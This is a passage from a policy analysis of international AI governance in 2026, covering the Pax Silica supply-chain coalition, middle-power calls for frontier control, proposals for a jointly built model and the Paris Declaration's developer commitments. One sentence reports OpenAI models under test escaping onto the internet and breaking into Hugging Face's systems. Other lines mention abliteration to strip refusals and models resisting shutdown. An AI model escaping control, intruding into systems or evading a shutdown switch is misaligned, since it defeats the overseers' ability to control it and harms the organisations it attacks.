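- Hospitals, banks and other essential services get notice before any withdrawal that is not an emergency.

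Partners would also have to log how they used the model, protect what they found and report flaws to whoever could repair them. The difficult case is an allied intelligence service that wants to keep a flaw secret for its own use. The United States could hardly forbid this while the NSA did the same, but it could limit the agreement to civilian agencies and companies.

Finally, both the government and the developers would have to accept the rule. Anthropic cannot guarantee access if Commerce can override its promise with a letter, and a promise from Commerce does not oblige Anthropic to send anyone a model. The British institute ran into the first problem in June and the second in September.

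Neither the US government nor the developers had published such a rule by early December 2026, and the G7's "trusted partners" scheme had not produced a public agreement. Anthropic had come closest. In August it began offering Mythos 5 through a security product, and on 6 October it opened a programme with three tiers of access, to which security teams can apply. Existing Glasswing members moved into one of the tiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use the newest version, Mythos 5.2, through the company's verification programmes.

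These tiers give an allied bank or power company a regular way to apply, which it did not have in April. But they are only one company's terms for its customers, and they do not limit what Commerce can do. Lifting the June controls did not settle whether the department may treat remote use of a model as an export, so another letter could still end an ally's access.

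## Pax Silica: membership through the chip supply chain

Allies could not stop Washington from cutting off their access to Mythos in June 2026, but some of them control parts of the chip supply chain that American AI companies need. Nvidia's best chips usually depend on a Dutch lithography machine, a Taiwanese factory and South Korean memory. Since December 2025 the United States has been bringing such suppliers into a group called Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace". Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it.

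### What a member signs

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Other accounts give more founders. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders. The accounts probably differ because several governments took part in the launch without signing.

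The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long. Its signatories want a reliable supply chain for AI and fewer "excessive dependencies" on particular suppliers. Without naming a country, they object to overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices", which are standard American complaints about China. They plan to work together on eight parts of the supply chain: software, frontier models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals and energy.

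Most of the wording is soft. In the firmest passages, members see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own technology protection rules and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. The text contains no condition for joining, no voting rule and no way to expel a member. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that the European Commission has confirmed the text is not legally binding.

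Members also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. This would be the most valuable benefit for an ally without frontier models, but it helped little in its first real test. The European Commission announced on June 25 that it had signed for the European Union (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Washington's ban on foreign use of Anthropic's two newest models was still in force at the time.

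### From seven members to 24

India had joined by March 2026, and Finland and Sweden by June. The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in late June. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced they were taking part, and Helberg said Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join the same week, bringing the total to 24. Kertai counts 25 signatories by August.

A looser joint statement on "AI opportunity" gained supporters faster. By 26 June, 35 countries had endorsed it, Helberg said in *AI security* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Kertai describes its aims as wider access to AI, more development and use of it, and better digital infrastructure. A government can support those aims without having a mine or chip factory. Lithuania, for example, endorsed the statement in June.

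The newer members mostly supply something other than chips. Chile is the world's largest copper producer, Kazakhstan is the largest uranium producer, and Panama has its canal. The State Department offered up to $50 million for a system, beginning in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to identify risky cargo and speed the rest through customs. Bean suggests in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. A transit country could therefore help a chip coalition enforce those controls even if it makes nothing the coalition needs.

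In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Bean, writing after the June summit, found few concrete results.

### What members bring

The case for choosing members by what they supply is strongest for the Netherlands, which is harder to replace than other members. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government licenses their export.

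| Member | What it brings | Could other members replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Not for many years |
| Japan | Chemicals and optics for chipmaking | Only slowly, because chipmakers have to requalify materials |
| Australia | Critical minerals | Partly, depending on the mineral |
| United Arab Emirates | Investment, including through the state-owned firm Mubadala, and competitive sites for data centres | Largely; Japanese and Singaporean investors are also possible backers of the fund |

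India's membership is harder to explain by the chip supply chain. India has many chip designers and a huge market for AI, but it isn't essential to any step in chipmaking. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Indian media presented Pax Silica mainly as a semiconductor group, while the State Department always described it as more about AI. India's membership makes more sense under the State Department's description, because a coalition that wants to sell AI systems needs customers as well as suppliers.

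Members were chosen on more than their role in the chip supply chain. In an early analysis, CEPA, an American think tank, found the criteria for joining unclear and pointed out that neither Singapore nor Israel holds a significant choke point. Germany, France and Italy had no seats of their own at the time, despite their chip industries. CEPA concluded that Washington preferred governments whose foreign policy matched its own. Germany and the Netherlands later joined, which weakens this criticism, but Canada and France were still not full members in late 2026.

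Helberg told IANS that Pax Silica would keep growing "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". It has no published rule for admission, so an applicant can't tell whether to improve its mining capacity or its relationship with Washington. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, publishes the factors it considers when admitting members.

The American government is also at the centre of what Bean describes as a hub-and-spoke model, in which each member signs the common declaration and may then make its own agreement with the United States. With 24 members, this takes at most 23 agreements, far fewer than if every pair negotiated. The model is quick and lets each partner contribute what it does best. But it gives the Dutch and the Japanese, who both sell chipmaking equipment, no obvious way to settle a common position before talking to Washington.

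Companies do not sign the declaration, although governments can do very little of what it describes without them. Members say they want to mobilise the strengths of "strategic companies and firms", but they had not announced clear partnerships with such companies at the time of Bean's assessment.

### Taiwan

Taiwan would be near the top of the list if supply were the only test, because of TSMC. It took part in the launch as a guest, as did the EU, Canada and the OECD. Bean later counts Taiwan as part of the group, but separately from the 24 countries. Taiwan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November.

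The obstacle to full membership for Taiwan is almost certainly diplomatic, because China objects to other governments treating Taiwan as a state. Guest status lets Taiwanese officials attend without forcing every member to take a position on whether Taiwan is one. But guests are not entitled to take part when members decide what counts as sensitive technology, and much of that technology is in Taiwan.

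The group may lose less from the arrangement than Taiwan does. The United States can negotiate with Taiwan directly, and American export rules already cover many chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. A coalition without the United States would lack these tools, so it would need Taiwan as a member, or at least a formal agreement with it, to control the supply of advanced chips.

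### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered some of the members in San Francisco for what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". They signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

Early reports disagreed about who had signed. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian article drawing on the Financial Times, lists eight US partners, omitting Singapore. But the State Department's release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants". Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names all ten beneath a State Department photograph: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. These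 are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, but it is not clear that they did. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still referred to nine participants besides the United States.

The signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security. They promise to diversify their suppliers and to protect technology that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. Under their shared definitions, as described in Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), sensitive technologies include software, materials, components, know-how and production processes, and critical infrastructure includes energy, transport, communications and digital platforms. Helberg said the scope is this broad for a practical reason,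 which is that the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries.

The declaration provides for five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs that attract investment
- technology security and resilience

The Pax Silica declaration creates no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint restrictions on exports to China. Each government still decides for itself what to restrict, so the signing did not change what a company in Japan or Israel could lawfully sell.

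The working group on technology security could change that by agreeing on a list. The members could also use the group to improve AI safety by writing a common standard for protecting model weights, which any coalition that shared weights would need. Weights seem to fit the shared definition of sensitive technology because they are software that a rival would gain from stealing. The members have not announced a plan to write such a standard.

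Pax Silica now has something like three tiers, although nobody has formally created them.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on AI opportunity | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and more use of it |
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 by June 2026 | Cooperation on AI supply chains |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

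If the Netherlands has not signed, the smallest group lacks the government with the tightest choke point in the chip supply chain, and its efforts to protect chipmaking know-how would have a large gap.

### Is supply a good admission test?

A country's role in the chip supply chain is easier to judge than its values. Anyone can find out which countries make lithography machines, but founders could argue for years about whether Singapore is democratic enough. Choosing members by supply also admits useful governments that a values test would exclude, such as Qatar and the UAE, which are monarchies, and Kazakhstan, an authoritarian republic. A coalition that needs their minerals, energy or money can't easily wait for them to reform, as Dario Amodei's coalition of democracies would have to.

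It is hard to decide how much supply is enough, because almost every country has some mineral, port or power station that an AI company might use. A stricter test would be whether the coalition's controls would fail if the state stayed outside. The Netherlands and Japan would pass, and so would Taiwan, though diplomatic obstacles could keep it from joining. Panama and the UAE would probably fail as suppliers, but a coalition could have other reasons to want them, such as preventing smugglers from moving chips through their territory.

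Admitting countries that don't make a component does not help the group control its supply. If three countries make it and only two have joined, a buyer can still turn to the third. New members also don't weaken existing controls while each government makes its own export decisions. They would, however, make it harder to agree on a common list by consensus, because each would bring its own trade interests and a veto. Ten governments are more likely to agree on such a list than 24, which may be why the November text started with fewer.

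The founders can learn almost nothing about a country's ability to make AI safe from its place in the supply chain. A government can regulate an essential chemical producer well and still have nobody who can test a model or protect its weights. Members of Pax Silica describe trustworthy AI as essential to their security, but their declaration does not require them to test anything. Helberg emphasizes growth, and he told IANS that "there's no ceiling to technology". Pax Silica has gathered many of the suppliers that Zelikow and colleagues wanted for their group in 2024, but its declaration does not make access to hardware conditional on safeguards.

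Choosing members by what they supply can also create resentment if the burdens fall unequally. The United States has asked partners to coordinate their export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Pablo Chavez, a researcher quoted by CEPA, calls this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." A Dutch minister who refuses ASML a licence to export to China has to explain to the company why an American supplier may sell there. Unless the coalition's rules also bind the United States, other members have good reason to keep their promises vague.

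An essential supplier could, in principle, bargain for better terms. The Netherlands could ask for dependable access to American models in return for cooperating on lithography controls. But ASML relies on American parts and technology, so neither side could demand too much from the other. Even a modest exchange would still give an ally more than the promise to "endeavor" that it has now.

### Objections from outside and inside

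China responded to the San Francisco Declaration the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, 观察者网 reported. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation, and that the signatories' own companies would lose a market.

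The complaint about ideology is weak because Pax Silica's members have many kinds of government, but the complaint about exclusion is fair, since reducing dependence on China is a large part of the group's purpose. The economic argument is also partly right, because moving away from the cheapest supplier costs money. The United States would reply that dependence is risky too, since a supplier can cut off exports during a dispute. That risk is serious because China controls much of the world's rare earth processing. Allies that lost access to Mythos in June could say the same about depending on the United States.

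Some European governments share part of China's worry, though for different reasons. France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites, and sees it as contrary to the EU's goal of relying less on foreign technology. Other EU members fear that broad American rules could limit their freedom to regulate. The Commission still signed the first declaration, which committed it to very little, but agreeing to a common control list would be a much harder decision.

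The strongest public opposition has come from inside a member country. The United States and the Philippines plan an industrial zone about the size of 3,000 football fields on the island of Luzon. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila on 13 August, and that tens of thousands of people were protesting against the project by mid-November.

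Helberg had made the American case for the zone in June, before these protests, presenting it as a way to speed up industrial investment and saying that the benefits of innovation should reach "everyday people". Bean sees room there for chip packaging, mineral refining and manufacturing at lower labour costs, but notes that the partnerships with companies are not yet settled. Residents must therefore weigh a definite loss of land against jobs that no company has firmly promised. Their answer also matters to the coalition, because a later Philippine government could cancel an unpopular zone after other members had come to depend on it.

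## Middle powers organising without the United States or China

Pax Silica's members each deal mainly with Washington. Middle powers, states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight, have also begun to organise among themselves. In September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, a group led by Norway and Finland published an appeal for tighter control of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the first signatories, 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, on 22 September, the Dutch government published the text with 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

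### Three requests and six absentees

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region can get expert help with testing. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels.

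The first request is a little odd because companies can promise to test their models, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and none of the first 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer.

The only requirement for joining was a leader's willingness to sign. Denmark and Canada are on the list with Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and other leaders can still add their names. At least eight of the first 20 countries also take part in the American-led Pax Silica, so signing was not a break with Washington. One of them is Norway, whose minister expects Pax Silica to improve the country's security (Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*).

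The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The UN Security Council met the day after the Dutch publication. Four of its five permanent members had not signed, and any of them could veto an attempt to make the requests binding through the Council. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed that week's calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) repeated that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

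### Britain as a broker

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek common global principles and standards (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The United States and China are both members, so under Burnham's plan a middle power would organise the great powers rather than work without them.

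In a UN speech, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). This may be why Britain did not sign the Call, since a broker is more credible if it hasn't already endorsed one group's text. But in the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*), which may make Britain seem less neutral to China.

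On 30 November Burnham gave a committee of MPs more detail, in an exchange that one of them published as Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Britain's AI Security Institute had just written to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He proposed four principles:

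- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must check how developers manage risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, with powerful models in the hands of "good actors" and out of reach of bad ones.

The last principle requires a test for who counts as a good actor, and nobody has written one yet. A G20 agreement would need Chinese support, and China will want to know whether its companies and agencies qualify. The principle will mean little if Britain lets each government decide, but Britain may lose the agreement if it tries to settle the question.

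Burnham calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and wants the G20 to adopt it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the weekend before he met the MPs, and plans to talk to OpenAI's Sam Altman. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that no other government has agreed to the Compact so far.

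The most obvious obstacle is the American government, which hosts the G20 in Miami this December before Britain takes over. A White House official said in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact. It has less reason to block the Compact's four principles than the new institution proposed in the Call, because existing bodies such as the British institute could do the checking. The institute plans to publish technical standards before Miami. Burnham was also careful to call the principles "guardrails", which he said was President Trump's word.

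The Greek news site Enikos summarised a Politico analysis on 4 December that lists further difficulties, including China's own ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside the British government. Burnham has also chosen to pursue the international agreement before a British AI law. That avoids a British law conflicting with the eventual standards, but he will be asking other governments to accept rules that Britain does not yet impose.

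### Building a model together

Neither the Call nor the Compact would give a middle power a frontier model of its own. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that such states build one jointly. They call them "AI bridge powers", countries with many engineers and substantial data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The proposal does not list members. The infrastructure it would use is mostly European, though its contributors also work in Canada and South Korea.

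The economic case is that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while the cost of training it is the same whether one country uses it or twenty. Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the leading developers:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

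If ten countries split the 2028 cluster equally, each would pay about $2.1 billion, not counting salaries and running costs. Most Western European countries could afford that. But the projection assumes past trends will continue, and Abecassis and colleagues note that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. At $100 billion, the low end of that forecast, each country's share would be $10 billion. A developer also has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier.

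The members would start far behind the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share at about 5% in 2025. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, or roughly half a million in total if all of them open on time. If the members could use those chips together, they would have enough for a serious training run, but probably not enough to keep up with several American companies at once.

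In *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post for Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make the case again after Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos. They think a few countries should start and admit others once the common institutions work. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and investors, while other members could contribute chips, specialised data or industry. They are more optimistic than before about combining computing power, because new techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. Nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these techniques at the scale of the largest models, and they accept that the techniques do not produce more chips. Europe has about a tenth of the American total, and they expect the gap to remain substantial until at least 2030.

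Skilled people may be easier to find. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This somewhat overstates the talent available to a partnership, because it includes people born in Canada or France who now work for American companies. To recruit them, a partnership would have to match their salaries or offer a project they liked better.

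The plan has no voting formula. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee appointed managers who can act without waiting for consensus, and suggest that each state's access to the model could depend on its contribution. They mention CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one guide to sharing costs. Richer members of CERN pay more, but every member has one vote. Equal voting is easier to accept in a laboratory that publishes its results than in a project building a model with military uses. Germany, for example, might not want to pay the largest share of an AI project that smaller members could redirect.

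Members would also have to decide where to keep the model weights. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the partnership should license the model, run it centrally for everyone or release it openly. Central hosting keeps the weights in one place, which lowers the risk of theft, but the host country could then cut the others off, as Washington did in June. Hosting the model in two member states would protect against that, but there would be a second copy to guard.

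The partnership would not end dependence on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the chips would have to be American for now. Washington could require licences for their sale, as it does for other buyers, so a government that feared losing access to a model might instead have to worry about losing the supply of chips for the next one.

### What could these states make a developer do?

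It is harder to say whether a coalition can bind developers whose home governments are outside it. These developers would rather deal with the US government. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)).

Market access is probably middle powers' best lever. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The service returned about a month later with clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data. Italy got these changes acting alone, and the EU can go further under its AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover.

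But a developer can also withdraw from the members' markets. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe because of regulatory uncertainty. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, a quarter of it from the coalition's members. It would rather spend $5 billion on the coalition's tests than lose $25 billion in sales. But it would stop selling to the members if they demanded that it abandon a model it expected to earn $50 billion from.

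Market rules also work best on products, but some of the worst dangers arise before a product exists. The British institute's letter concerns companies that use AI to build their next models, which they can do without selling anything in Europe. Members could make sales conditional on how a company treats its unreleased models, for example by requiring it to show them to independent evaluators. That would influence a company in California only if it needed customers in member countries.

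Washington could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large coalition could withstand such measures better than Italy alone if its members agreed beforehand not to make separate deals.

Chipmaking machinery gives middle powers only limited leverage over AI developers. The Netherlands signed the Call, and ASML's machines are irreplaceable, but ASML sells to chipmakers, not AI developers. If the Dutch government stopped exports tomorrow, existing factories would keep making Nvidia's chips with the machines they have. An embargo might take years to slow OpenAI, and meanwhile it would raise chip prices for the coalition's own members. Japan, which supplies other essential equipment, did not sign. The machines are more useful as a deterrent. If Washington threatened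 to withhold chips from a joint European project, the Dutch could threaten to slow deliveries to American factories, though ASML also needs American parts.

The coalition also has some testing capacity. Signatories Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU together hold half the seats in the network of AI safety institutes. Their testers can examine any model on sale without asking permission, and governments could refuse to buy models that fail. They depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, except where the AI Act applies. The MP Liam Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with his principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people inside the companies, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene.

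Middle powers can still use diplomacy, and they have written important rules without the great powers before. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. But governments that signed it could destroy their own mines, whereas those signing an AI agreement would mostly be promising to control somebody else's models. The landmine ban has also weakened as members have grown more afraid of Russia. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the Call, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty.

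An agreement among middle powers could still matter if American policy changed. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the Trump administration wants other countries to follow its lead on AI but is divided about what that lead should be. If Congress or a later president decided to require independent testing, adopting a standard that 20 countries already used would save time, and American companies selling abroad would have a reason to prefer it to a new one.

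### Does another developer make the race worse?

A joint frontier model would give member countries more independence, but it would also create another set of weights to steal and another team under pressure to release models before its rivals.

Abecassis and colleagues answer that a partnership of states would not have to chase short-term profit. It could concentrate on reliable models for hospitals and governments. It might also attract researchers who care about safety, and so push companies to improve their own practices to keep those researchers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that access to somebody else's model does not make it safe. In July 2026, they note, OpenAI models under test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only those who train and test a model can decide what behaviour to reward, and European governments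 now have no part in those decisions.

This is a reasonable argument for wanting influence, but it does not show that the partnership would use that influence well. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Abecassis and colleagues also promise members stronger military capabilities, hope to "track or even surpass the AI frontier" and warn that the opportunity is closing, which are the same reasons companies give for being unable to slow down.

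The proponents' answer is believable if the partnership is much more careful than the companies, but weak if it is only about as careful. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%, and a third developer that is just as careless raises it to 27%. To bring the total back to 19%, the newcomer's example would have to lead both of the others to halve their own risk to about 5%. If the newcomer's risk is only 2%, the others need only reduce theirs to about 9%.

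The founders could improve the odds by agreeing on safety terms before they have a model to compete with, such as letting any third of the members halt a training run until outside evaluators have examined it. They could also stay some months behind the frontier, which would still leave members with a usable model if a foreign government cut off their access. Abecassis and colleagues reject a strategy of following, partly because they expect its disadvantages to grow. They also doubt that members could rely on open-weight models instead, since governments may stop developers from releasing the most dangerous ones. But a follower would put less pressure on the leaders to hurry, and hospitals and banks would be much better off with a model six months out of date than with none.

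## Companies as members: the Paris Declaration of 2026

Middle powers have little legal authority over developers in California, but they can ask these developers to sign a promise. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, tried this on 9 November 2026, when about 50 leaders, executives and researchers met in Paris and by video. Companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on the same footing as governments. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no seat for companies, and companies do not sign the Pax Silica declaration.

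### Who signed and who stayed out

The Dutch government lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain, France and Japan had not signed September's Call for Control.

Of the nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, and Microsoft builds models and rents out computing power. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada make language models, while Hugging Face hosts models that others publish. Black Forest Labs in Germany makes image generators, Domyn in Italy makes models for industries such as finance, and Synthesia in Britain makes videos with AI presenters.

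Six of these companies come from the United States, Germany and Italy, whose governments did not sign. Macron therefore got promises from OpenAI and Anthropic that he could not have got by negotiating with Washington.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies but only six governments, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list omits the tenth company, the Tokyo developer Sakana AI, and it is not clear why. The Canadian list also has four civil society signatories, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

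Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI and the main chip companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, are also missing, as are the governments of Germany, India and South Korea.

It is not clear why these companies stayed out, but they do not object to voluntary promises in general. Six weeks earlier, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed an accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has each company set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech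 leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

A third pledge, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, followed on 4 December. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on world affairs, then led confidential talks on the principles, which include prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). People from government, universities and civil society also contributed, but the principles are mainly a pledge by companies. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a BBC report that calls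 five companies signatories, while the foundation describes their participants only as contributors.

| Company | White House accord, September | Paris Declaration, November | Dumfries House Principles, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Reported as signatories |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | Absent | Reported as signatories |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | Absent | Not named |
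| Microsoft | Not named | Signed | Reported as a signatory |

Google and Nvidia were thus willing to make promises to their own government and to endorse principles that avoid regulation. The Paris text goes further by mentioning oversight by national authorities and responsibility for damage abroad. That may be why they stayed out, but they may just as well have wanted to avoid annoying the White House.

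### What each side promised

The declaration has some commitments for governments, some for developers and some for everyone. Signatories "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Who | Commitments | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
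| Developers | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; be able to shut models down | Acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards; recognise the need for continuous risk management and monitoring |
| Everyone | Build a common framework for evaluating models; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share warnings | Explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help |

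The shutdown promise is the most valuable of these. It covers models during training and internal use, when a developer has nothing on sale and foreign market rules have little force. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, such as a model running on OpenAI's own computers. It does not cover the copies of an open-weight Mistral model that thousands of people have downloaded, because Mistral cannot switch them off.

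Publishers of open-weight models seem to have influenced the passage on safeguards too. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and in the same sentence they stress the benefits of open-weight development. The text doesn't ask publishers to test before release whether a model's safeguards survive the technique.

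Developers support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which weakens the promise. A company that already allows outside evaluation can carry on as before, and one that doesn't could argue that its existing practice is to test its own models.

The joint promise to follow national standards also has a problem, because the most important national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is the American government, which did not sign and whose testing institute has no power over developers. The companies would still have to follow the EU's AI Act when they sell in Europe, but the law already required them to do so.

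The Paris Declaration covers some of what coalition members might share: harmless test results, warnings about incidents and the beginnings of common rules. It does not give any government access to a model, or give anyone model weights. So the companies could sign alongside Bahrain and Sierra Leone without worrying about whether either country could protect sensitive information.

### Admission, verification and penalties

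According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the declaration "remains open to new endorsements", but there is no rule on who may join or who decides. If a developer with a poor safety record asked to sign, the existing signatories would have no agreed ground for refusing. They might not want to refuse anyway, since they want as many developers as possible to accept the promises.

Open entry works well enough for a statement, but it would work badly if the signatories later began to make decisions together. The Dutch list has 18 signatories, half of them companies. A two-thirds majority would take 12 votes, so the nine governments could not pass anything without the support of three companies. On the Canadian list, with ten companies and six governments, the companies could have won a simple majority vote without any government.

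The Dutch version of the declaration includes verification among the tasks that need "tangible and immediate results", but the word is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version. Neither version explains who would verify anything or how.

The shutdown promise, at least, would not be difficult to test. An evaluator could ask the company without warning to halt a training run, and then measure how long it took. The company could then resume from the last saved version of the model. If the run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour's interruption would cost about $200,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. Testing whether the switch still works when a model is trying to avoid it would take more effort.

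The promise to protect whistleblowers might help expose some violations. An engineer who knew that a company's shutdown mechanism did not work could tell a government confidentially. But France cannot stop an employer in San Francisco from dismissing that engineer, so the protection would depend on American law.

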